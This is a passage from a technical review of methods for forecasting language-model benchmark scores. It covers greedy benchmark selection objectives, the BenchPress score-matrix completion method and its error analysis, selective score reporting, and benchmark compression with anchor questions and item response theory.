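|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| D | **1.56** | **1.4** | 0.96 | **0.49** | 0.57 |
| F | 1.00 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Facility location adds D, which raises D's own credit from 0.2 to 1 and E's from 0.2 to 0.8, a total gain of 1.4. Entropy adds F because A explains none of F but 4% of D. But running F gives information about F alone, and the explained share on the unselected tests is 0.43, compared with 0.57 when D is added. The entropy rule favors any test that correlates with no others. Such a test might measure a rare and valuable skill, or it might be mostly noise, and the correlations can't show which.

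The explained shares vary widely around the average of 0.57. With A and D selected, they are 0.81 each for B and C, 0.64 for E and zero for F, so a developer who cares about F has to run it. In a third round, explained variance and facility location both add F, and entropy adds D. All three then have the same set, so the choice of objective matters most when the budget is very small.

Mutual information does well in this example, but a small change reveals its weakness. Its gain for a candidate v is

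**½ log (variance of v unexplained by K / variance of v unexplained by the other unselected benchmarks)**

If the remaining benchmarks predict v almost perfectly, the denominator is close to zero and the gain can be very large. Suppose we add two tests, G and H, that have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and none with the rest of the suite. If we choose by mutual information, we now pick G first, because its gain is 1.96 and A's is 0.96. But G explains only 14% of the variance on the other seven tests, compared with 24% for A.

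Smola found the same pattern in real data. On MMLU, the other subjects explain 99.3% of the variance of the subject that mutual information picks first. On a sparse matrix that merges nine leaderboards, the rule picks some of the eight nearly identical columns of MT-Bench, a conversation test with scores for only three models in the matrix. The rule relies most on tiny unexplained variances, which are the hardest part of a correlation matrix to estimate.

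Entropy and mutual information come from work on where to place sensors. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Guestrin, Krause and Singh, 2005) proposed mutual information because it gave better placements than choosing the points of highest entropy. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) developed the idea in a journal article with the same title. A sensor at the edge of a room has few neighbours to predict it, so choosing by entropy tends to put a sensor there even if much of what it measures lies outside the room. Temperatures vary smoothly between nearby points, and a statistical model of that smoothness can supply the correlations in advance. But benchmark correlations have to be estimated from the scores of a limited set of models, which probably explains why mutual information transfers badly to benchmarks.

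A contamination test by Smola shows the weakness of entropy in practice. To imitate leaked questions, Smola raised the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark by a fifth of the score range. Selecting benchmarks by facility location or explained variance never put the inflated benchmark among the first five picks. Selecting by entropy did so in 90% of the trials on MTEB, a collection of tasks for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. The inflated scores had made the benchmark harder to predict from the others, and selecting by entropy favors benchmarks that are hard to predict.

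### What the greedy guarantee covers

There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the number quickly becomes unmanageable as the set grows. Smola therefore uses greedy selection. For facility location, greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a set of the same size.

The guarantee depends on submodularity, which means that a benchmark never adds more value to a set after other benchmarks have been added. Facility location has this property because the better a benchmark's current stand-in is, the less a new one can improve on it. If the best set of k benchmarks has value V, adding all k to the current set would close the remaining gap to V. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so the best single addition closes at least 1/k of it. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1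 − 1/k)ᵏV, which is less than V/e, or about 37% of V.

Explained variance is not submodular, so the gain from adding a benchmark can grow after another is picked. Suppose the candidates are a reading test, three pure mathematics tests, and a test of mathematical word problems, which requires both skills. The reading test alone predicts none of the pure mathematics tests, but it helps predict them once the word problems are picked, because the regression can subtract reading skill from the word-problem score and isolate mathematical skill. Smola gives a general example of this kind. If reading accounts for half of the variance of the word problems and mathematical skill accounts for 90% of the variance of the pure mathematics tests, the gain from the reading test rises from 1.5 to 1.85. In the real matrices, between 10% and 14% of the candidates' gains grew after a pick.

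Das and Kempe handle such cases with the submodularity ratio, which measures how close an objective comes to having diminishing returns. The 63% guarantee holds at a ratio of 1 and weakens at lower ratios. For two benchmarks, Smola calculated average guarantees of 51% to 60% for explained variance on the four main matrices. Mutual information has no such simple guarantee, and it can even fall as the set grows, because it is zero both when no benchmarks are selected and when all of them are.

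These percentages are a poor guide to how good a forecast will be. In the six-test suite, the best pair for facility location is {A, D}, with a value of 4.6, and 63% of that is 2.9. Test A alone has a value of 3.2, so the pair {A, B} would meet the guarantee even though it explains only 23% of the variance on the remaining tests. A good part of the guaranteed value comes from the selected benchmarks themselves, which count fully towards the objective but need no prediction.

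Greedy selection does much better in practice than its theoretical guarantee. Smola compared it with an exhaustive search over all sets of three benchmarks. On each of the four main matrices, greedy selection averaged at least 98.8% of the best value for facility location and at least 97.7% for explained variance. The guarantee is therefore not the reason to prefer one objective over another.

A larger concern is that the guarantee applies to an objective calculated from estimated correlations, so it does not limit forecast error if those estimates are wrong or if new models follow different patterns. The expected R² from the formula can be checked against the actual R² on held-out models. For five MMLU subjects selected by explained variance, the actual R² was only 0.001 below the expected value. On the merged leaderboards it was 0.116 below, mostly because many held-out models had no scores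 on some of the selected benchmarks.

Smola also scored 30 random sets of five benchmarks in every split of the data to test whether a higher value of each objective goes with better forecasts. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the objective and the actual R² was 0.97 for explained variance, 0.81 for facility location, 0.56 for entropy and 0.29 for mutual information. On the merged leaderboards, it was about 0.3 for explained variance and facility location and close to zero for the others, so maximising an objective precisely is of limited use there.

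### Cross-validated results and a withdrawn recommendation

Smola tested the objectives on 11 score matrices with 50 splits each. The splits came from ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times with the models in a different random order each time. In each split, Smola used about nine-tenths of the models to compute the correlations and select the benchmarks, and held out the remaining tenth. All the objectives used the same splits, so Smola could compare them pair by pair, with confidence intervals that allow for the overlap between training sets.

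Scores on one MMLU subject predict scores on the other 56 with an R² of 0.860, and five subjects selected by facility location give 0.919. The typical (root-mean-square) error, in standard deviations, is the square root of 1 − R², or about 0.37 with one subject and 0.28 with five. If the models' scores on a subject had a standard deviation of 15 points, these errors would be about 5.6 and 4.3 points.

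MMLU is an easy case. It is one benchmark divided by subject, and two principal components account for 90% of the variance in the subject scores, according to the first version of the paper. Reaching 90% takes six components on MTEB and eight on the merged leaderboards. The table gives the R² on ten of the matrices with five benchmarks selected. The eleventh, BenchPress, is so sparse that no objective beat random choice.

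| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects (5,452 models) | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v1 (57 MMLU subjects and five other tests) | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 (42 sub-tasks) | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| HELM MMLU | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.740 |
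| HELM Lite | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.729 | 0.669 |
| HELM Classic | 0.541 | 0.352 | 0.450 | 0.508 | 0.418 |
| MTEB (text embeddings) | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| MTEB, 2026 version | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark collection | 0.475 | 0.458 | 0.183 | 0.426 | 0.306 |
| Nine merged leaderboards (118 models, 114 benchmarks) | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |

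Either facility location or explained variance comes first on nine of the ten, and entropy leads by 0.002 on the other, HELM Lite. The choice between facility location and explained variance hardly matters. Across 144 combinations of matrix and number of benchmarks, facility location was significantly behind explained variance in 22, by at most 0.006, and never significantly ahead. Smola recommends facility location as the default.

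The merged leaderboards and Epoch AI's collection are closer to the task of forecasting quite different tests from one another. An R² of 0.614 leaves a typical error of 0.62 standard deviations, so the predictions are much less useful than the figures for MMLU suggest. The splits are also random, so a held-out model often has close relatives among the training models. Scores are harder to predict for models that were released later or come from families missing from the training data.

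Good selection also requires enough models to estimate the correlations reliably. With a random tenth of the models for training, facility location still reached an R² of 0.918 on MMLU, where a tenth is about 545 models. On the merged leaderboards, where a tenth is about 12 models, its R² fell to 0.137, level with random selection.

Smola's first version of the paper recommended mutual information for small budgets and did not test facility location. The recommendation relied on results such as an R² of 0.83 from the single MMLU subject that mutual information picked, against 0.65 for entropy's pick. But rounding errors had determined entropy's pick, because all benchmarks are exactly tied at its first step when scores are standardised. Smola now breaks the tie in favour of the benchmark with the highest explained variance. With that rule, entropy beats mutual information on MMLU by 0.027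 with one subject, and mutual information was not ahead in any of the 50 splits. With larger sets, neither is consistently better, and Smola withdrew the recommendation.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, had meanwhile compared facility location with the two original objectives on MMLU and MTEB, and also noticed that entropy's first pick can be arbitrarily bad. Training on 70% of the models and holding out 30%, they found an R² of about 0.86 from one MMLU subject and 0.92 from four. Facility location was the strongest method over nearly the whole range. Smola adopted their version of the objective, so the two papers are not fully independent, but their results on MMLU agree closely.

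No single set of benchmarks is best for the sparse matrices. Facility location chose the same five MMLU subjects in all 50 splits, but on the merged leaderboards its choices for different splits had little in common. Smola repeated the selection on random samples of 80% of the training models, and the alternative sets predicted no worse than the originals. Many benchmarks on these leaderboards are about equally good stand-ins, so a developer can choose among them for convenience or price.

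A selection rule has to account for what its earlier picks already cover. Smola tested a simpler "hub" rule that doesn't do this. It ranks the benchmarks once by how closely they are connected to the rest and takes those at the top of the list. On MMLU, its five picks had an average correlation of 0.98 with each other, and their R² of 0.875 was lower than that of random sets.

The objectives also account only for the benchmarks included as targets. Smola removed one group of related benchmarks at a time, selected five from the rest, and used them to predict the removed group. On MTEB and the merged leaderboards, these selections did no better than random ones. When Smola included the removed group as a target but still selected only from the other benchmarks, R² for that group rose from 0.668 to 0.707 on MTEB and from 0.555 to 0.611 on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. A developer who adds agent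 tasks to a suite should therefore rerun the selection as soon as a few models have scores on them, even if the agent tasks are too expensive to select.

### Allowing for cost

MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions each, so limiting the number of subjects doesn't reliably limit cost. Smola's cost-aware version repeatedly adds the benchmark with the highest gain per question among those that still fit the budget. It then compares this set with the best single benchmark that fits the budget and keeps the better one. This guards against filling the budget with small tests when one large test would be worth more.

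With 1% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, cost-aware facility location reached an R² of 0.836. Random selection reached 0.707, and facility location that ignored cost reached only 0.373. A limit of 140 questions allows only one of the smaller subjects. The version that ignored cost took the first subject on its usual list that fit within the limit, but that list ranks each subject by what it adds to those above it. A subject that complements several large ones may be a poor choice by itself, which probably explains why this version did so much worse than random selection.

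An even simpler rule, adding the smallest subjects first, does nearly as well on MMLU as cost-aware facility location. It was slightly better at three of the seven budgets Smola tested, by at most 0.006, and slightly worse at the other four. The subjects overlap so much that many small ones predict the rest about as well as a few carefully selected ones. On MTEB, whose tasks range from 100 to 8.8 million samples, making facility location cost-aware made no significant difference.

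Choosing many small tests looks less attractive once you count the work of setting each one up, which includes connecting it to the evaluation software, loading the data and checking the output. Smola added a fixed charge for each test equal to the median cost of a benchmark, which is 173 questions for MMLU. No MMLU subject then fit the 1% budget, and the cheapest-first rule fell behind at all but one of the larger budgets. On MTEB, at a budget of 0.2%, cost-aware facility location beat the cheapest-first rule by 0.190.

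The number of questions can also be a poor measure of what a benchmark costs to run. On HELM MMLU, benchmarks with more questions generally use more tokens (rank correlation 0.83), but on HELM Lite, where the tasks differ more, the correlation is only 0.14. When the developer paid by the token, selecting benchmarks by tokens improved the results more often than it harmed them. A developer can also include compulsory tests, such as safety evaluations, from the start and use the greedy rule to choose other benchmarks with the remaining budget.

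Smola compared running selected benchmarks in full with asking questions drawn at random from all 62 benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard v1. With 800 or more questions per model, the selected benchmarks gave better estimates of the full profile, and at 12,800 questions their R² was 0.043 higher. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which covers all 62 benchmarks and counts those run in full as known exactly. Purely random sampling is also a weak way to choose individual questions, since a designer could concentrate them in a few benchmarks or choose informative questions.

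### Preserving rankings and selecting without scores

Some developers only want to know whether a small set of datasets ranks models as the full suite does. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) selects datasets with a greedy rule of the same form as facility location, and tries nine measures of similarity between datasets. It defines a subset's "coverage" as the correlation between the models' average win rates on the subset and on the full suite. A model's win rate is the share of other models it beats. Reaching 95% coverage took one of 16 datasets in HELM, one of 58 in MMLU, and 21 of 74 in BigBenchLite, a collection of varied language tasks.

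Coverage of 95% is a much weaker result than explaining 95% of the variance. A single test can rank models of very different strength almost correctly without showing where each is unusually good or bad. Random subsets also did well, reaching the same coverage with an average of 2.5, 2.3 and 25.2 datasets. The figure of 21 for BigBenchLite comes from the best of the nine similarity measures. With ordinary correlation, the rule needed 42, far more than random selection.

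Subramani and colleagues also report near-zero errors when they predict the remaining scores of held-out models. These are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical error of 5 percentage points would be only 0.0025. The researchers warn that a developer could run only the datasets on which its model does well and then claim to have covered the whole suite. An outside forecaster can reduce this risk by fixing the set of benchmarks before seeing any results for the new model.

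All these methods need a table of past scores, which a new suite does not have. Yao and colleagues therefore apply facility location to the text of the questions, which requires no model scores. They run each question, with its answer or scoring criteria where available, through an embedding model and use the similarity of the resulting lists of numbers in place of correlations. This method can also pick individual questions from many benchmarks rather than whole benchmarks.

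They tested this on 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 questions and 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 80 selected questions, about two per benchmark, the estimate of a model's overall score had an average relative error of 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random questions. Errors for the five separate areas, such as coding and mathematics, were larger, at 14.1% and 21.3% respectively. Errors in different areas partly cancel in the overall score, so the overall estimate can be accurate even when the estimates of individual abilities are poor.

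With only 18 models, Yao and colleagues could estimate the similarity of questions better from the questions' text than from the models' past answers, because the estimates from answers changed considerably with the choice of models. For whole benchmarks, they used score correlations instead, which were reliable because thousands of models had been scored.

They also used the text to put the 35 benchmarks in order of selection. MMLU comes first, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version, comes 25th because its questions cover similar topics. This could help the designer of a new suite spot duplicates, but similar questions may not produce similar scores. For example, strong models that all score near the maximum on MMLU may still differ on MMLU-Pro, which the text alone can't show.

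## The case for filling in a score table from five or ten tests

Smola's method and the 2024 observational fit both require every new model to have scores on a fixed list of predictor benchmarks. Public scores rarely meet this requirement. The release reports for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 cover 40 and 43 language benchmarks respectively, but developers choose different tests and change them over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore designed BenchPress to work without a fixed list. It combines public scores in one large table and uses whatever scores a model already has to predict the missing ones. If a new model has too few scores, the developer can run five or ten well-chosen tests and use BenchPress to estimate the rest.

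### The table and its two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with the release posts, technical reports and model cards of a few recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They then searched the documents of other models mentioned there, and filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 their table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells had a score. They merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, because leaving them separate would have made prediction too easy, and then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the smaller table.

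To find out how many factors to use, they hid some of the scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute. This method fills the gaps with guesses, finds the best approximation of the table with a given number of factors, replaces the guesses with values from that approximation, and repeats. The error was lowest with two factors. They then removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one separately from older models and two thirds of its own scores, so that the predictions couldn't rely on similar models released around the same time. Two factors were again best for logit scores, while one, two and three factors did about equally well for raw scores.

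In blocks of the table with no gaps, two factors explain between 91% and 98% of the variance. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions. The top two of five directions always explain at least 40% of the variance, even in random data.

The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tasks. Rankings on the second factor do not follow overall strength. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5.

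### How BenchPress fills a gap

BenchPress predicts a missing score in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to its logit, here log(s/(100 − s)). Leave ratings and other scores that are not percentages as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark as Smola does, using the mean and standard deviation of its known values.
3. Fit the formula below to the known values and use it to predict the missing ones.
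4. Undo the standardisation and the logit to return to the original scale.

**x(m, b) ≈ global mean + offset of model m + offset of benchmark b + u(m) · v(b)**

Here x(m, b) is the standardised value for model m on benchmark b. A model's offset is the average of its known values minus the global mean, and a benchmark's offset is calculated the same way from its column. The rank-2 correction is the product of u(m) and v(b), which are lists of two numbers each. It raises the prediction where the model's strengths match what the benchmark tests.

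BenchPress chooses these numbers to minimise the squared errors on the known values plus a penalty, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of all the numbers in u and v. The penalty prevents extreme corrections for models with few scores. Finding u and v together is difficult, but finding either is easy if the other is fixed. Alternating least squares therefore begins with random numbers, holds every v(b) fixed, and solves for each model separately:

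**u(m) = (VᵀV + 0.1 I)⁻¹Vᵀr**

V has one row v(b) for each benchmark the model has taken, r lists what remains of the model's values after subtracting the offsets, and I is the identity matrix. The algorithm then holds every u(m) fixed, solves for each v(b) in the same way, and alternates between the two steps. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

Suppose a model's known values average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and its correction on the target benchmark is −0.3. Standardising sets every benchmark's mean to zero, so the global mean and the benchmark's offset are zero, and the prediction is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the target's logits have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the predicted logit is 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, which corresponds to a score of 75%. Without the correction, the predicted score would be 81%. The benchmark's average logit corresponds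 to 62%.

Each prediction therefore uses three numbers about the model (its offset and the two in u(m)), although Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe scores as largely determined by two. Ruan and colleagues also used three capability scores.

### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 12 prediction methods, each with seven ways of transforming the scores. They repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and made about 20,000 predictions with each combination. BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63 points, compared with about 10 points for predicting each benchmark's average. Some methods based on simple regressions were about as accurate but left at least 14% of the hidden scores unpredicted because too few models or benchmarks overlapped.

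BenchPress also put two models in the right order on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. It was less reliable at identifying the best models. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top tenth contained 72% of the models in the true top tenth.

The error does not depend much on how the researchers built the table. When they required a different minimum number of scores, or no minimum, it ranged from 3.8 to 4.9 points. An update in August 2026 enlarged the filtered table to 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores, and the error was 4.43 points, the lowest of 329 configurations. BenchPress had lower errors, 2.87 and 2.89 points, on tables built from HELM and from Every Eval Ever, a community collection of evaluation results. But predicting each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.12 points on HELM, so BenchPress's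 error there is low partly because the scores are easy to guess.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores. The prompt for each score contained the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models already tested on the target benchmark.

| Predictor | Sees names of models and benchmarks | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.50 points |
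| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.70 points |
| BenchPress | No | 4.63 points |

When given the names of the models and benchmarks, GPT-5.5 could use information about them from its training data, and may have memorized some of the published scores. Its advantage would probably shrink for a new model that wasn't in that data. Without the names, it did no better than BenchPress and cost more to run.

BenchPress also beat the 2024 observational method on this table. The older method needs a complete block of predictor scores, which the table does not have. Its median error was 5.94 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the eight most widely reported benchmarks and estimated the missing scores, and 12.17 points when they filled in the whole table first. The comparison gives BenchPress an advantage because it could use about 15 known scores for an average model, while the better version of the older method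 used at most eight. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider the 2024 method better suited to predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones, a problem developers of new frontier models often have.

Independent tests under harder conditions found larger errors. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested a low-rank completion method modelled on BenchPress and excluded all other models from the target model's developer. On 18 HELM tasks with half of the cells known, the mean absolute error was 10.5 points with 93 models and 13.9 points with ten. With ten models and only a fifth of the cells known, it was 20.8 points. These figures are not directly comparable with 4.63, because mean errors are usually higher than medians and Helm and colleagues calculated the known scores from only half of each task's questions. But they show that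 ten reference models are too few for this method to work well. Helm and colleagues reduced the error with ten models to 12.0 points by also comparing the text of the models' answers to similar questions.

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, used an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. They held out whole models and revealed whatever scores those models had on 15 selected benchmarks. A version of Smola's correlation formula had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 standard deviations, little better than predicting each benchmark's mean. Their neural network, trained on artificial tables, reduced the error to 0.91. They did not test the BenchPress algorithm.

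### Choosing the five tests

Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose their predictor benchmarks, which they call probes, by greedy selection, adding one benchmark at a time. To test a candidate set, they hide all of a model's scores except those on the set, predict the hidden scores, and restore them before moving to the next model. They then add the benchmark that gives the lowest median error over all 2,604 known scores. Facility location and explained variance are alternative criteria based on a set's correlations with other benchmarks rather than on prediction error.

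| Candidates and search | Five selected benchmarks | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark, greedy | GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
| 25 low-cost benchmarks, greedy | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |
| 25 low-cost benchmarks, all 53,130 sets | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, τ²-bench Telecom, MathArena Apex 2025 | 4.47 points |

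GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard questions from many fields. Codeforces is a rating for competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 consists of abstract puzzles, and Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several languages. MATH-500 and AIME 2026 test mathematics. MMLU-Pro accounts for 12,032 of the roughly 13,200 questions in the low-cost greedy set.

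Greedy selection comes close to finding the best set. Trying every low-cost combination reduced the error by less than a tenth of a point. For the unrestricted set, the researchers searched all combinations of five from 30 promising benchmarks and found the same five that greedy selection had picked. Longer greedy sets sometimes include near-duplicates, such as AIME 2025 after AIME 2026. AIME has only 30 questions, so a second contest helps average out the noise in the first.

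These errors are probably lower than a forecaster would get on new data. The researchers selected the probes using the same scores they used to measure the error, so the selected probes could fit chance patterns in this table. They warn that the figures do not show how well a fixed set of probes would work elsewhere, and they recommend repeating the selection when the table changes.

The error figures for BenchPress also count a measured probe as a prediction with zero error. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 22 known scores. If a forecaster reveals ten of them, ten of the 22 errors are zero. The median of 22 values is the average of the 11th and 12th smallest, which here are the two smallest errors among the 12 hidden scores. Suppose those 12 errors are 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 points. The median error is then 1.25 points over all 22 scores, but 5.5 points over the 12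 that BenchPress had to predict.

The effect is smaller for the five-probe sets because most models have many more than five scores. At most 420 of the 2,604 known scores can come from the probes, so the reported 3.93 points is between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the errors on the hidden scores. With ten probes, the reported figure could be as low as the 26th percentile, so part of the improvement from adding probes comes from the extra zero errors. The convention also makes the greedy rule favor widely reported benchmarks, since every known probe score adds another zero.

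### When to trust a prediction

A forecaster also needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on the error, and eight mattered by both of their error measures. A benchmark is easier to predict if it has many known scores, if models score similarly on it, and if another benchmark correlates with it at 0.85 or higher. A model is easier to predict if it has many known scores, if another model closely matches it, and if the table includes recent models. Predictions were also more accurate for reasoning models and for models with high scores.

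Removing all benchmarks from the target's own category made no detectable difference. A developer predicting a coding score may not need other coding tests if scores on some test in the table correlate closely with scores on the target.

Two tests can seem more closely related than they are, though, when few models have taken both. The researchers matched 132 of the 133 benchmarks with the other benchmark that correlated most strongly with each, and the median correlation was 0.97, but some of these figures come from only five models. GDPval, a test of professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a web-search benchmark, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this reflects the choice of five frontier models. With five models, two unrelated tests have about a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.88 in either direction, so a search through a hundred candidates would find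 several by luck. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page gives a more typical figure, a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks on the errors from other hidden scores to estimate the risk of each prediction. The inputs include how much alternative prediction methods disagree and how many relevant scores the table contains. The median error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk. Some of these predictions are probably for benchmarks where most models score about the same, which makes them less useful.

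They also turned the risk estimate r into an interval with conformal calibration:

**90% interval = prediction ± q × r**

To find q, they divide the size of each error in the other test folds by its estimated risk and take the 90th percentile of these ratios. The resulting intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60% would typically come with a range of about 46% to 74%. That is too wide for many decisions, even though the median error is under 5 points. The intervals are also reliable only if new errors resemble those on the hidden scores, which is doubtful for an unusually capable model.

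More reference models make the intervals narrower. The researchers took 23 widely reported benchmarks and varied the number of models with known scores on each:

| Models with a known target score | Median error | Typical width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.83 points | 32.3 points |
| 10 | 4.96 points | 25.3 points |
| 15 | 4.93 points | 23.3 points |
| 20 | 4.69 points | 23.0 points |

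Most of the gain comes from the sixth through tenth models, so the developer of an expensive new test has reason to run about ten existing models on it before relying on BenchPress. This result does not contradict Helm and colleagues' poor results with ten models in total, because the rest of the table was still available in this experiment.

### Scores that are missing for a reason

Most of these tests hide published scores at random, but developers do not choose at random which scores to publish. Helm and colleagues note that whether a score exists depends on the developer, the release date and the expected performance. In Every Eval Ever, only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of model pairs share no benchmark. Helm and colleagues still removed scores at random in their own experiments, so they did not measure how much the pattern of missing scores matters.

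Predictions of missing scores could be too high if developers publish only their better results. Suppose a model's scores vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 4 points, the factors do not capture this variation, and the developer publishes only the two thirds of scores that are highest relative to that level. If the variation is normally distributed, the published scores average 2.2 points above the general level and the unpublished ones 4.4 points below it. Predictions based on the published scores would then be about 6.5 points too high for the missing ones. Testing the predictions by hiding some of the published scores would not reveal this bias, because the developer selected all of those scores in the same way.

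Developers also have harmless reasons to leave out a score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no reported MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models, and notes that the strongest models now score near the maximum on both. MATH-500 is one of the five low-cost probes, so a forecaster who wants to use that set for new models may have to run MATH-500 themselves, and the results may do little to distinguish the models.

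*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report scores selectively. It compared capability estimates based on benchmarks that frontier developers had reported at least once with estimates based on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant evidence of either practice. This makes a large general bias less likely. But the test compares whole groups of benchmarks, so it could miss a developer that leaves out a few bad results for one model.

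If forecasters run the same tests on every new model and use all the results, developers can't choose which of that model's scores go into the forecast. This doesn't correct the reference models' scores on the target benchmark, which may still come mostly from developers whose models did well on it.

### Scores from different test settings

The table also combines scores that developers and others measured in different ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different evaluation software can change it by more than 5. Some of BenchPress's error therefore comes from the data. BenchPress predicts roughly the score that would be publicly reported, which may differ from the result of a carefully controlled test.

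The researchers reduce the problem by choosing one preferred setting for each model and benchmark, but they still include some results from other settings. For HumanEval, the published *benchpress score matrix* uses scores obtained without tools when they are available. Otherwise, it includes scores obtained with tools and marks them as non-standard. Its GAIA column covers just 103 text-only questions, so a forecast from it would not be a forecast of the full GAIA score.

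Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, uses each model's highest score across settings to measure the upper end of what the model can do. It also adjusts scores for random guessing and known errors in the questions, and drops models with fewer than four scores. Using the highest score makes sense for forecasting what a model can achieve with a good set-up, but it favours models that people have tested in many settings. To predict a model's performance in one specific set-up, a forecaster should run the probes and as many reference models as possible in that set-up, and use the public table only to fill the gaps.

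## The case for keeping the benchmark and running fewer questions

Nearly all the questions in BenchPress's low-cost set of probes come from one very long test, MMLU-Pro. A forecaster who asks only a hundred or so of its questions can keep the same predictors and formula at a small fraction of the cost. This approach is called benchmark compression. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, includes only methods that use the questions they keep to recover a predefined full evaluation's score, ranking or choice of model.

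A short test gives a noisier score than the full benchmark, and the noise carries over into any forecast based on that score. How much this matters depends on how the questions are chosen and on how much the models differ.

### The error of a random sample

Suppose a model answers a share p of a long benchmark's questions correctly, and the forecaster runs it on n questions drawn at random. The standard error of the estimated score is

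**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

For a model that scores 60%, a sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.9 points. The estimate is off by about 3.9 points on average, and by more than 9.6 points in one sample out of twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. A sample of this size gives a smaller error on a short benchmark because it covers more of the questions. Running 100 of GAIA's 165 questions gives a standard error of 3.1 points, but saves much less.

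Careful selection reduces the error by using what is already known about the questions. Suppose the questions fall into three equal groups, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones, 65% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 60%. A random sample may contain too many easy or too many hard questions. Drawing equally from the three groups removes that source of error and lowers the standard error for 100 questions from 4.9 to 3.8 points. The remaining error is smaller when the questions within each group are more alike. If the model always got every question in a group right or every one wrong, one question per group would give its exact score.

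### Anchor questions and item response theory

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, looked for such groups in the answers of earlier models. Their simplest version has four steps:

1. Describe each question by a list of ones and zeros that records which earlier models answered it correctly.
2. Sort the questions into clusters with similar lists, making as many clusters as there are questions to run.
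3. Take the question nearest the centre of each cluster as its anchor, and give it a weight equal to the cluster's share of the benchmark.
4. Run the new model on the anchors only, and add up the weights of those it gets right.

With three anchors weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model that gets the first and last right has an estimated score of 70%.

These lists have one entry for every earlier model, and two questions can have similar lists by coincidence. A second version therefore describes each question by a few numbers from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT models the chance that a test-taker of given ability answers a given question correctly. The two-parameter form in the paper is

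**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · θ + β))**

Here θ is the list of the model's abilities, α measures how strongly the question draws on each, and a higher β means a harder question. With a single ability, researchers often write the exponent as −a(θ − b). The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b. On a question with a = 2 and b = 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of 12%, 50% and 88%.

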